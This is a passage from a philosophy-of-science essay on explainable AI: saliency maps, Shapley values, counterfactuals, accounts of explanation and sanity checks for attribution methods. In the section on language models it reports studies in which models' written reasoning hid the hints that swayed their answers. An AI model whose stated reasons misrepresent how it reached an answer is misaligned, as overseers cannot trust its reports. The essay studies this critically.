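Perini argues that biologists draw diagrams, rather than relying on words alone, because diagrams suit functional analysis, which the philosopher Robert Cummins described as explaining what a system can do by what its parts can do. (Despite the name, this is nearly the opposite of functional understanding, which ignores the parts.) One figure can identify the parts and show how they are related by where it places them, while a text has to describe the relations one at a time. A printed list of the positions of the enzyme's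 amino acids contains the same information as a drawing of its structure, but nobody can see the shape in the list. A simple causal claim, however, such as that HIV causes AIDS, gains little from a drawing.

Biologists also use diagrams to work out explanations. William Bechtel and colleagues, in *Why Do Biologists Use So Many Diagrams?* (2022), examine the kinds of diagram that biologists use to develop and modify their accounts of the mechanism behind circadian rhythms, the daily cycles of living things. If a scientist revises her account of the mechanism by altering the diagram, the diagram is hard to dismiss as an illustration of an explanation that exists elsewhere in words.

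Páez counts a subway map as a case of understanding without explanation. Perini's encyclopedia entry *Visual Representation* gives a reason to question this. It argues that leaving things out does not by itself make a schematic figure inaccurate, because the conventions for reading the figure determine which of its features represent anything. By convention, a subway map represents the order of the stations but not the distances between them. A good subway map is therefore true, and a patient person could write out its content as a list.

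This gives saliency maps only limited support. The placement of the symbols in the enzyme diagram shows how the parts work together, but a saliency map copies the placement of its pixels from the photograph, which shows nothing about how the parts of the network are connected. A drawing in which income and past record feed into an "and" gate would be a functional analysis of the loan model. Two bright squares side by side are not a functional analysis, because they would be arranged the same way if the model used the "or" rule.

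### Pictures without an alphabet

Meynell (2013), in *Parsing pictures*, accepts that an approach like Perini's may work for diagrams but denies that it works for photographs and electron micrographs. The greys in a micrograph shade into one another, any difference in tone might matter, and nobody can list the symbols it contains, let alone translate them. According to Mößner, Perini's fallback for such cases is that a micrograph is true if its shape is a geometric projection of the sample's shape. Meynell thinks this abandons the original method. Perini also objects that demanding a translation into words assumes that only words can be true. Mößner finds this objection weak, because a critic could just as well take the failure of translation as evidence that such pictures cannot be true.

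Meynell also objects that pigeons and macaques can recognise what is in a picture, and it makes little sense to credit them with following conventions. She further doubts that pictures need to be true to be useful in science. Many philosophers think of scientific theories as models, and a model fits its target well or badly without being true or false. William Goodwin, whose criticism Mößner reports, makes the related point that a picture can be important to the expression of an argument without being one of its premises.

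These objections are weaker against saliency maps than against micrographs, because a saliency map is a table of numbers displayed as colours. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries, and a program could state each one exactly in a sentence, though the result would be tedious to read. Viewers get much rougher information from the colours, since few people can tell a score of 0.62 from one of 0.66 by its shade of orange.

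Natural recognition doesn't help either. The photograph lets people recognise the dog's face under the red patch, but nobody can recognise a gradient by sight. The familiar face may even make the map seem easier to interpret than it is.

Sartori (2025), in *Why We Love Pictures (for the Wrong Reasons)*, makes this argument against Meynell with the picture of the black hole M87*. The picture is a heat map whose colours stand for the intensity of radiation. If it worked by resembling its object, viewers should conclude that the black hole is a reddish-yellow doughnut. To learn anything from it, a viewer needs an interpretation that turns colours into intensities and what Sartori calls a key, which turns features of the heat map into features of the black hole. The key includes a scale factor that converts the ring's width on the page into its real width. Below, "key" covers both steps.

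Sartori separates what a picture means from why anyone should believe it. The picture of M87* is believable because of how the astronomers made it. Four teams, forbidden to talk to one another, turned the same telescope data into images, and all of them got a ring that was brighter in the south. The researchers also ran their programs on artificial data from objects of other shapes, and the programs produced different shapes. This gave them good reason to think that a different object would have produced a different picture. Researchers can likewise test whether a saliency map depends on the network by altering the network and seeing whether the map changes.

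### Explanations as things in the world

Some philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, have defended the ontic view, on which explanations are things in the world rather than representations of any kind. On this view, the faulty wiring itself explains the house fire, and a sentence about the wiring only reports the explanation. Páez allows for something like this in a footnote, where he writes that if explanation is a relation between things or events, then factivity means that those things must exist or those events must occur.

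On the ontic view, the explanation of a trained model's output is the computation that produced it, in which the inputs were multiplied by the weights, layer after layer. Every output therefore has an explanation, even if no human could follow it. Páez's argument that people lack access to the inner workings of a deep network would then show only that they cannot find or grasp the explanation, not that none exists.

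This removes the objection to pictures, but on this view a paragraph of text isn't an explanation any more than a heat map is. Both can only describe an explanation, well or badly. The view also leaves the practical question unanswered, because an applicant who asks the bank for an explanation wants somebody to tell her about the computation its servers have already run, and she needs some way of judging what they tell her.

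### A saliency map with its key

Suppose a network has labelled a photograph "sports car", and one pixel on the car's roof is bright on the saliency map. What the bright pixel means depends on how somebody made the map. Here are three possibilities, with invented numbers:

- *Gradient.* If the most influential colour channel of this pixel changed by a tiny amount, the network's raw score for "sports car" would change by about 0.8 times that amount, either up or down.
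- *Occlusion.* If a grey square covered the patch around this pixel, the probability of "sports car" would fall by 0.3.
- *Integrated Gradients.* As a heavily blurred copy of the photograph turns step by step into the photograph itself, this pixel contributes 0.8 to the rise in the raw score for "sports car".

Each of these is a proposition that someone with access to the network could check and find false. They are different propositions, so a pixel can be bright under one key and dark under another without either map being wrong. Sarpong and Commey give the simple case of a model with one feature and the output $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. At $x = 1$ the curve has almost levelled off, so the slope is only 0.034 and a gradient map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of 0 gives the feature 0.993, the full rise in the output between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$.

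The choice of baseline can even reverse the sign of a pixel's attribution. Suppose the score is a plain weighted sum, and a pixel with a weight of 2 has a brightness of 0.3. Integrated Gradients multiplies the weight by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. Against a black baseline, the pixel gets $2 \times (0.3 - 0) = +0.6$. Against a mid-grey baseline, it gets $2 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.4$. The pixel counts in favour of the label on the first map and against it on the second. This also happens outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most features of the same input.

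The way a program displays the scores also affects what a viewer can learn from them. Simonyan and colleagues' maps show absolute values, so a viewer cannot tell whether brightening a pixel would help or hurt the label. Many programs also scale the scores so that the highest one always gets the strongest colour. A map on which every score is tiny can then look as dramatic as one on which a few pixels determine the label. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It covers these display choices as well as the baseline, the class and the exact output under study. The completed checklist fits in a short paragraph, which serves as a key to the map.

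The loan model shows what goes wrong without a key. If the approved applicant's two advantages are drawn as squares, and the scores are scaled so that the highest is fully bright, both squares are fully bright whether the scores come from occlusion or are Shapley values with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Under the occlusion key, this means that losing either advantage would have cost her the loan, which is true only of the "and" rule. Under the Shapley key, the same picture means something that is true of the "or" rule too. If she is told only that bright means important, she can't tell whether a single default would matter.

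The scores have no agreed meaning. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) starts from the fact that different methods give completely different scores for the same model, and compares three ways of reading the scores as measures of relevance. In earlier tests on data sets built from logical rules, the same researchers found that information about the class tended to lie in the order of the scores, although the usual assumption is that high scores mark what is relevant.

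### Why a sports car, and not what?

A key also has to specify the alternative. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sorts users' questions in two ways. A user may ask why the network chose a label, or why it chose that label over another. The question may also be about a narrow class, such as sports cars, or a broad group, such as cars. The paper presents three maps made from one photograph and one network, for the questions "Why sports car?", "Why sports car and not convertible?" and "Why sports car and not other cars?". Most saliency methods address only the first question, as do most of the tests used to compare them.

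Slopes show why the answers differ. Suppose that brightening a pixel on the wheel raises the scores for "sports car" and "convertible" by 3 units each. The pixel is bright on a map for "Why sports car?" but dark on a map of the difference between the two scores, because $3 - 3 = 0$. A pixel on the roof that raises "sports car" by 1 and lowers "convertible" by 2 is bright on the difference map, because $1 - (-2) = 3$. The first map would mislead a user who wanted to know why the network rejected "convertible", even if every number in it were correct.

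There is a further catch, which a user would have no way of spotting. Networks usually turn their raw scores $S_k$ into probabilities by the formula $p_A = e^{S_A} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, where the sum runs over all the classes. The slope of the logarithm of the probability is then

$$\frac{\partial \log p_A}{\partial I} = \frac{\partial S_A}{\partial I} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}$$

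The first term is the slope of the raw score for class $A$. The second is the average slope over all classes, weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. A map based on probabilities therefore compares the label with every alternative, while a map based on raw scores does not. Elisha and colleagues use probabilities in all their tests, so even the tests for questions that mention no alternative involve this comparison. Their distinction between the two kinds of question is useful, but it is less clear in the mathematics than in the wording.

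### Reasons in fluent sentences

If propositional form mattered most, language models would be the easiest models to explain, because they can give reasons for their answers in good English. But those reasons may have had nothing to do with the answers, and researchers have found ways to test whether they did.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one test of whether a model's explanations are faithful. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, picks answer A and explains that staying late seems generous. The researchers then insert a single word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now picks B, but not if its answer stays the same. The test is attractive because it does not require anyone to look inside the model. However, these models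 generate text with some randomness, so an answer can change for reasons unrelated to the new word.

Models have done badly on such tests. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options of a multiple-choice question. This swayed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the changes. In these cases the written reasoning is a rationalisation, much as Ehsan and colleagues had suggested.

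A different test uses counterfactuals. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explain an answer by editing the input so that the answer should change. The researchers feed the edited text back to the same model and count how often the answer does change. Each doubling in model size is associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in that rate, after controlling for data set, model family and prompt style. The larger models' edits also overlap more with the words that people pick out as reasons.

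This is real progress, but a successful flip shows only that the model can find an edit that works. The edit may not involve the words that produced the original answer. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive because it associates the film's title with good reviews. When asked for an edit, it changes "enjoyable" to "unbearable", and its answer flips. The edit passes the test, even though the model based its original answer on the title.

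*Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the earlier experiments, reports that faithfulness, meaning how often a model's stated reasons are the real ones, depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One study it covers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were substantially more faithful than comparable models that do not. That study used only one kind of misleading hint on one set of questions.

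Nobody has an independent record of a model's true reasons to check its written explanations against. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method instead. The researchers find the input word with the highest attribution score and train the model to give that word as its reason. They regard the result as closer to the truth about the model than what it wrote unaided, though not as the whole truth. Attribution scores are usually shown in a bar chart or heat map, but here they are used to correct an explanation in words.

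### What form decides

Requiring explanations to have propositional form rules out a heat map without a key, because nobody could say what would make it wrong. But sentences can have the same defect. "Income was the most important factor" is as indefinite as an unlabelled bar chart until someone supplies the method and the baseline. With a key, the map has the same content as its caption, so they are true or false together. The requirement is therefore easy to meet, and meeting it is no evidence that an explanation is good.

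*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* applies the same test to words and pictures. They need only be reasonably accurate and allow the audience to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. The applicant's two squares do well on that test under the occlusion key and badly under the Shapley key, and putting either into clear prose would not change that.

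## Do accepted accounts of explanation apply to neural networks?

A true, clear statement about a model still doesn't explain an output if it lacks the structure an explanation needs, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism. Páez thinks nobody can supply this structure for a deep neural network. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher disagree. In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), they argue that four standard accounts of explanation fit neural networks just as they fit anything else scientists study. Much of Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* is a reply to them.

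### Why complexity might not matter

Erasmus and colleagues begin with the claim that making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility thesis. Suppose we explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by saying that someone brought a magnet near it and that magnets attract steel. A physicist could replace that law with several detailed laws about forces and friction, and add the exact distances. Her explanation would be harder to understand, but the ball's movement would still follow deductively from laws and facts, as Hempel's account requires. Similarly, a mechanism can have a million parts and still be a mechanism.

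Under this thesis, some poor explanations count as explanations. In a well-known philosophical example, someone puts a hex on a sample of salt, which then dissolves in water. An explanation that cites both the hex and the law that salt dissolves in water includes an irrelevant detail. Erasmus and colleagues still count it as an explanation, though a worse one.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity damages understanding rather than explanation. They hold that a person understands something only if she has an explanation of it and can grasp that explanation, which depends on her training and abilities. She can therefore have an explanation without understanding it. They also conclude that the supposed trade-off between a model's accuracy and its explainability is really a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. Páez, by contrast, believes that people can understand opaque models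 without having explanations of their outputs.

But the thesis shows only that an explanation remains an explanation when more detail is added. It does not show that anyone has explanations of neural networks, so Erasmus and colleagues still have to produce some.

### Four explanations of a mammogram grade

Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to grade the density of breast tissue, which is a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, learned from 41,479 mammograms, and assigns one of four grades. Its grades matched those of expert radiologists 77% of the time on test images and 90% of the time in later clinical use.

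A deductive-nomological explanation, which is Hempel's kind ("nomological" means involving laws), would list every weight and connection in the network, every pixel value in the image, and the rule that the network picks the most probable grade. The grade follows deductively from these. The loan model, which approves only applicants with a high income and no past default, is a smaller example. A single artificial neuron can implement it by adding the two inputs and outputting 1 if the total exceeds a threshold of 1.5. The applicant's inputs are both 1, and their total of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the model outputs 1.

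Páez objects that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". Páez argues that a trained network is a custom-made device that reflects one set of training data and serves one purpose.

This is only partly right, because although each weight is a particular fact, the weights together determine a grade for every possible mammogram, including those nobody has taken yet, which no summary of past cases does. Erasmus and colleagues could also count the weights as particular facts, alongside the circumstances of each case, and use the rules of arithmetic that the network follows as the general premises. The deduction would still be valid, but arithmetic is not a law of nature, so Páez is right that this is not quite the kind of explanation Hempel described.

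Hempel's other account, the inductive-statistical one, covers events that laws make probable but not certain. For example, a BRCA1 mutation helps explain a woman's breast cancer because it makes the disease more likely. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the classifier is usually right, citing its training method and data. Páez objects that Hempel's account was meant to explain individual events, not general reliability. The classifier's reliability also doesn't explain why it gave a particular grade, just as knowing that a program usually recognises cats doesn't explain how it recognised one.

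He is right about the mammogram classifier, but the statistical account fits some other models well. Many language models compute a probability for each possible next word and then pick one at random according to those probabilities. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.98 and "Paris" appears, the high probability explains why it appeared in the way Hempel had in mind.

The third account, Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical one, holds that we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it and the points where they met and changed one another. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because one sound wave meets its mirror image. Erasmus and colleagues treat the passage of an image through the network's layers as a causal process and the signals between artificial neurons as causal interactions. Páez regards this as only an analogy, because artificial neurons pass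 numbers to one another. Real physical processes do occur in the computer's circuits, but he claims that nobody could match them to the mathematical operations. He adds, following Durán, that each run of a program may use different physical parts of the machine.

The claim about matching is too strong. Engineers design chips so that particular electrical states stand for particular numbers, and a programmer can stop a network halfway and print the value at any neuron. If different runs use different circuits, that is a reason to describe the process at a higher level, as Erasmus and colleagues already do. A more serious problem is that Salmon's account does not separate the causes that mattered to the output from those that did not. A complete causal history would include nearly every pixel, even those in the black margins of the mammogram, because signals from all of them reach the output.

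The fourth account is the new mechanist one. Erasmus and colleagues treat the network's neurons and layers as the parts of the mechanism and signalling as their activity, in a process that starts with an image and ends with a grade. They leave out the circuits because scientists usually end a mechanistic explanation at parts that their field treats as basic. Páez answers that real mechanisms have parts with a location in space and time. Much of this disagreement is about whether the steps of a program count as activities. Even if they do, a neuron-by-neuron description is about as hard to follow as the list of weights, so some researchers look for larger working parts inside networks.

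### Can anyone know the weights?

Páez makes an argument that does not depend on the details of any one account. If "explanation" means the causes themselves, as on the ontic view, then every output trivially has one. Erasmus and colleagues agree that people who ask for explainable AI want something else. If it means a true description of those causes, Páez argues, nobody can give one for a deep network, because nobody can verify which weights produced the output.

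His evidence is non-identifiability, a known property of neural networks. He quotes a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which calls a model identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks are usually not identifiable. Suppose a network has two neurons in its middle layer and adds their outputs. Swapping all the weights of one neuron with those of the other leaves the network's function unchanged, so no amount of data could favour either version. A layer of ten neurons can be arranged in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways without changing the function.

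This would matter to someone trying to work out the weights from the training data alone, but not to someone who has the trained model, because they can read its particular weights in the file. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) separates the two situations: a person can have full access to a model's structure without knowing how it was trained, and can still try to explain its outputs from that structure. The rearranged versions would also give the same account of the output, apart from the numbering of the neurons.

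A bank's customers usually cannot open its model file because companies keep their models secret for commercial reasons, but the bank's own engineers can. Páez's claim that the true description of a model is "forever inaccessible to human subjects" is therefore false for deployed models.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that no deterministic law connects a network's inputs with its outputs, partly because repeated sampling might produce a different decision. But he concedes that a trained model does not behave stochastically. For a classifier like the one that grades mammograms, repeated sampling changes the output of LIME rather than the classifier's decision, as he points out. He also says that no class of inputs always leads to the correct decision, but the explanandum is the decision the model made, whether or not it was correct.

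One of his objections still holds, which is that people cannot see how the weights relate to the input features even when they can see every weight. In a linear model, each feature contributes independently of the others, but in a neural network the effect of changing one feature depends on all the rest. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this and describe it as a failure of understanding, since the explanation exists even though people can't follow it.

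Räz gives a reason to reject that description. Suppose someone answers a question about one output by citing the whole model, its training data and the entire training process. Räz thinks this is not an explanation, because it is far too large for anyone to grasp. In his view, an explanation must be both grounded in facts and graspable, at least by people with the right training, and these requirements conflict because shortening an account usually distorts it. If he is right, an account can be too complex to be an explanation, and this supports Páez's conclusion better than Páez's own claim about hidden weights does. The disagreement is then about what "explanation" means, since both sides accept that a complete list of weights exists and that no doctor could learn from it why the network graded a mammogram as dense.

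### Many cases from few premises

On some accounts of explanation, complexity affects whether something counts as an explanation. Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* gives the example of Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, on which science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws are a good example because the same short derivations cover planets, tides and cannonballs. The patterns must also restrict what can be substituted into them, since otherwise "if A then B; A; so B" would unify everything.

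The mammogram classifier is strict enough, because its first layer accepts only the pixel values of an image. But it applies only to breast images, and its derivations need a vast number of premises, roughly one for each weight. Prasetya concludes that such a network does not provide unifying explanations, and that we should therefore ask in what sense an AI system is explainable.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, welcome the rewording of the question but give two replies. The first is that a derivation from a less unified set is still an explanation, even if it adds less to our understanding. The second is that unification is a test for whole theories, and AI research does have unifying tools. The 18-layer design in their example can both grade mammograms and sort everyday photographs into more than 1,000 categories, and decision trees can approximate many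 different networks.

The first reply gives up much of what made Kitcher's account attractive. Kitcher used unification to exclude derivations that are valid but explain nothing. One such derivation uses the law that all hexed salt dissolves in water to conclude that a hexed sample will dissolve. Kitcher's account excludes it because a single pattern about salt in general covers more cases. If a derivation can explain while belonging to a less unified set, the one about hexed salt counts as an explanation again. The second reply is about the field of AI research, and a doctor who wants to know why one mammogram was graded as dense learns little from being told that the same design also recognises dogs.

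### Explanation in mathematics

The deductive explanation of a network's output included the rules of arithmetic among its premises, which suggests comparing it with explanations in mathematics. Buijsman (2026) makes this comparison in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, arguing that a machine-learning model is an abstract object, a specification that many different computers can carry out. When a faulty chip gives the wrong answer, people say that the computer has failed to run the model properly, so the model can't be identical with whatever one computer does. Strictly speaking, then, the causes are in the machine that runs the model and not in the model itself.

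Buijsman's account can do most of what the causal accounts were used for. An output still depends on the inputs, in that different inputs would have given a different output. The function the model computes also depends on the training data. For example, this dependence explains why early face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The training photographs showed mostly people with lighter skin, and more varied photographs narrowed the gap.

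Such what-if claims are hard to make sense of in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been 5, so Buijsman borrows a theory that allows for impossible situations. Changes to the input don't require such a theory. We can find what the loan model would have done for an applicant with a past default by computing $f(1,0)$ instead of $f(1,1)$, and both are ordinary values of the same function.

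The direction of explanation is a harder problem. A flagpole's height and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the flagpole's height, even though anyone can calculate one from the other. Mathematical relations seem to have no such direction. Some philosophers hope to find one in the many-to-one relation that usually holds between inputs and outputs. But the loan model outputs 1 only for the input $(1,1)$, so one can deduce an applicant's high income from her approval, even though the approval does not explain her income. Buijsman raises the same problem for methods like that of Wachter and colleagues, which find a nearest input for any desired output.

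He solves this by appealing to the order of execution. Every computer that runs the model has to read the input before it can calculate the output, and changing the output by hand would not change the input. This gives the right answer, but it relies on the order of events in physical machines, so his account still involves causes even though it was meant to do without them.

Mathematics also provides explanations by constraint, which show that something could not have been otherwise. Buijsman's example is a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues about risk scores. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Unless a test predicts perfectly, it will have at least one of three flaws: its risk estimates will be systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex will get a higher average risk estimate than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex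 will get a higher average estimate than carriers of the other. The theorem explains why developers who remove one kind of unfairness keep finding another, but not why any particular person received her score.

A customer who asks why a bank refused her may expect to hear the bank's reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that post-hoc methods cannot supply reasons. On one view, giving reasons means showing a decision in a favourable light from the standpoint of whoever made it, which assumes a decision-maker with recognisable beliefs and concerns. An opaque model is not such a decision-maker, and treating the output of a post-hoc method as the model's reasons could lead people to rely on it too much. The paper recommends treating these outputs as causal explanations instead. Buijsman would describe them in terms of non-causal dependence, but on either view the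 customer should learn what her result depended on.

### What if one condition had been missing?

On James Woodward's interventionist account, explaining an output means showing how it depends on the inputs. An explanation needs a generalisation that links changes in the inputs to changes in the output, and a statement of the actual inputs. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give the actual output for the actual inputs, and it must correctly give a different output for at least one change to the inputs. "The model approves applicants with a high income and no past default, and nobody else" easily meets these conditions because it is right about every possible applicant.

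Erasmus and colleagues leave this account out because they think it requires explanations to be deep or satisfying, which they regard as a separate matter. Páez finds the omission strange, since the account needs no physical laws or mechanisms and suits machine learning better than the four they chose. Buijsman notes that he had already applied it to machine learning, as had David Watson and Luciano Floridi. Watson and Floridi describe an "explanation game", which scores proposed explanations for accuracy, simplicity and relevance. A full list of a network's weights would score well on accuracy but very badly on simplicity.

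Attributions do not do well by Woodward's standard. In the loan model, lowering the neuron's threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 turns "and" into "or" without changing the approved applicant's Shapley values. Under "or", the value of income is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(1,1) - f(0,1)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Under the "and" rule, the brackets equal 0 and 1 instead. The table lists the scores alongside the answers to two what-if questions. Its third case is the rule that gives half a point for each condition.

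| Rule | Output with the high income only | Output with the clean record only | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions ("and") | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Either condition ("or") | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Half a point for each | ½ | ½ | ½ and ½ |

The first bracket in the formula tests sufficiency, meaning whether a high income would have been enough without the clean record. The second tests necessity, meaning whether she would have lost the loan without the high income. Under "or" each condition is sufficient and neither is necessary, while under "and" each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2024) call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations". The Shapley formula averages the results of the two tests, and nobody can recover them from the score.

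A reader might also treat the scores themselves as a rule that starts from 0 and adds one half for a high income and one half for a clean record. This rule gives 1 for the actual applicant and 0 for someone with neither advantage. Both are correct, because SHAP requires the scores and the base value to add up to the output. For someone with just one advantage, the rule gives one half, but the "and" model outputs 0 and the "or" model outputs 1. Replacing every feature with its baseline value is the only change whose result the scores are guaranteed to predict. That meets Woodward's minimum of one correct alternative, but only if the reader limits the rule to the applicant and the baseline, and then she learns nothing she could not have learned by running the model twice.

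Someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision therefore needs the values of $f$ that were averaged. Two features give only four values, but 20 give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$, so a usable answer has to generalise, for example as a short rule or a small decision tree.

Counterfactuals give what-if answers directly, but each one covers a single case. Páez quotes an earlier paper in which Buijsman writes that a counterfactual is "only helpful when it suggests a reasonable generalization". Suppose an applicant with a low income and a past default is refused under the "or" rule, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with a high income. This is true, but she may think that a high income is the only way to get one. A clean record would also have got her the loan, but the bank chose to mention only income.

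Both kinds of output also take the bank's rule for granted. An applicant with a high income and a past default gets the loan if the rule requires a high income or no past default, but not if it requires both. If the bank requires both, it can tell her that the default made the difference, but she might reply that requiring both did. Räz argues that people can reasonably ask why a decision came from this model rather than another, and that asking for the nearest successful input leaves that question out. In her case, the choice of rule may be what the bank ought to defend.

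### From an explainable output to an explanation

Even if every output of a network has an explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues argue, a heat map or a bar chart may not be that explanation, and they do not claim that it is. In their terms, post-hoc methods carry out *interpretation*, which means replacing an explanation that is hard to understand with one that is easier. For example, a short formula or a decision tree might replace the full deduction from the weights.

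They describe several ways of doing this. A *local* interpretation covers only some of the original cases. Their example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, giving 3 for both 3 and −3. For positive numbers, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" explains its behaviour without error. An *approximate* interpretation replaces the model's function with a simpler one that gives similar outputs. They class LIME and SHAP as both local and approximate.

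On this view, a method's product has to be an explanation in its own right, so it has to be tested separately. From the linear surrogate for the "and" rule, we can deduce the surrogate's output for the approved applicant, $\tfrac{3}{4}$. But this explains why the surrogate outputs $\tfrac{3}{4}$, and the applicant wanted to know why the bank's model output 1. Erasmus and colleagues write that when an interpretation changes what is being explained, the new explanation should have a special relationship to the old one. They admit that similarity between two things does not guarantee that understanding one will help anyone understand the other.

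The Shapley values do add up to the bank's actual output of 1, but the only general rule they suggest gives the wrong output for anyone with a single advantage. Without a correct general rule, there is nothing to deduce the output from, and the scores only divide it into two parts. They also don't describe the mechanism, because the neuron adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and no step in that process assigns half the output to each input.

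A small decision tree does better on the loan model because it gives the bank's rule, which can be used both to deduce the model's decisions and to answer what-if questions. For a real network, the tree will be wrong about some inputs, and a local rule will fail somewhere outside its range. For example, the rule "the output equals the input" gives −3 for an input of −3, where the network gives 3. The rule explains the network's outputs only to someone who knows that it fails for inputs below zero, and a LIME bar chart doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

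## Is what these methods say about a model true?

A linear surrogate for the bank's "and" rule gives 0.75 for an applicant the model scores 1. This error is easy to see because the bank's rule fits on one line. Nobody can write out the rule of an image classifier with millions of weights, so researchers need indirect tests of whether a heat map or bar chart is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model computes.

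### Testing without an answer key

In a deletion test, a researcher removes the features with the highest scores, one after another, and records how fast the output falls. If the scores are faithful, removing a high-scoring feature should lower the output more than removing a low-scoring one. But the program has to replace removed pixels with something, such as a grey patch, and the patch itself may change the output because the training images contained nothing like it. Retraining the network on patched images solves that problem, but then the researcher is testing a different network.

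A deletion test also favours whichever method shares its definition of importance. In the loan model, income has a Shapley value of one half under both the "and" rule and the "or" rule. A user who reads that value as the drop to expect when the applicant loses her high income is wrong under both rules. An occlusion score is right under both, but only because it is defined as the drop that the test measures.

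Another approach is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. If it stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. A researcher can also plant a cue, for example by stamping a small mark on every training picture of one class, and check whether the map highlights the mark. She then knows what a correct map should look like, but only for that artificial task.

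For ordinary tasks, there is no definitive standard against which to check an explanation. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) call this the ground-truth problem. They cite a complaint that developers choose a property, optimise their own method for it and then judge rival methods by the same property, so that benchmarks become "advertisement space".

### Heat maps from untrained networks

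The best-known randomisation tests are in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large image classifier, block by block, starting nearest the output. They drew a new saliency map after each of the 17 steps and compared it with the original. They also tested smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

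Plain gradient maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions of the image using the network's last layer with a spatial layout. The maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, even when every weight was random. This variant of the gradient method produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network.

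Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its map still showed the bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the model, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar. But when they included the sign of each score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the label and is lost in a map of absolute values, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

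In a second experiment, networks were trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. They reached more than 95% accuracy on those images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a digit as evidence for the label.

Part of the reason is that Integrated Gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. Against a black baseline, the black background of a digit scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the digit appears on the map. Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a single-layer network that slides one small filter across the image. Its gradient is constant in uniform areas and changes at edges, because different neurons switch on there. An edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

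Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced some of these failures. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. A map for an untrained network may reasonably highlight it too, so the two maps can look alike even if the method is not at fault.

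They therefore built tasks in which the correct maps would differ. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Both methods highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced different-looking maps for an untrained one.

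This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model. But someone with an ordinary photograph still can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, and highlighting the espresso rather than the baboon takes much less precision than ranking thousands of pixels correctly.

The randomisation test, even when done carefully, may be too easy to pass, and later work gives some support to this. All the methods compared in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) passed a version that randomised every weight of a simple network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier, finds that randomising the weights changes the maps a great deal, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion doesn't follow, because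 a program that used the network's weights to generate random speckles would also produce a new picture whenever the weights changed, even though its pictures would be worthless as explanations.

### Different rankings for the same prediction

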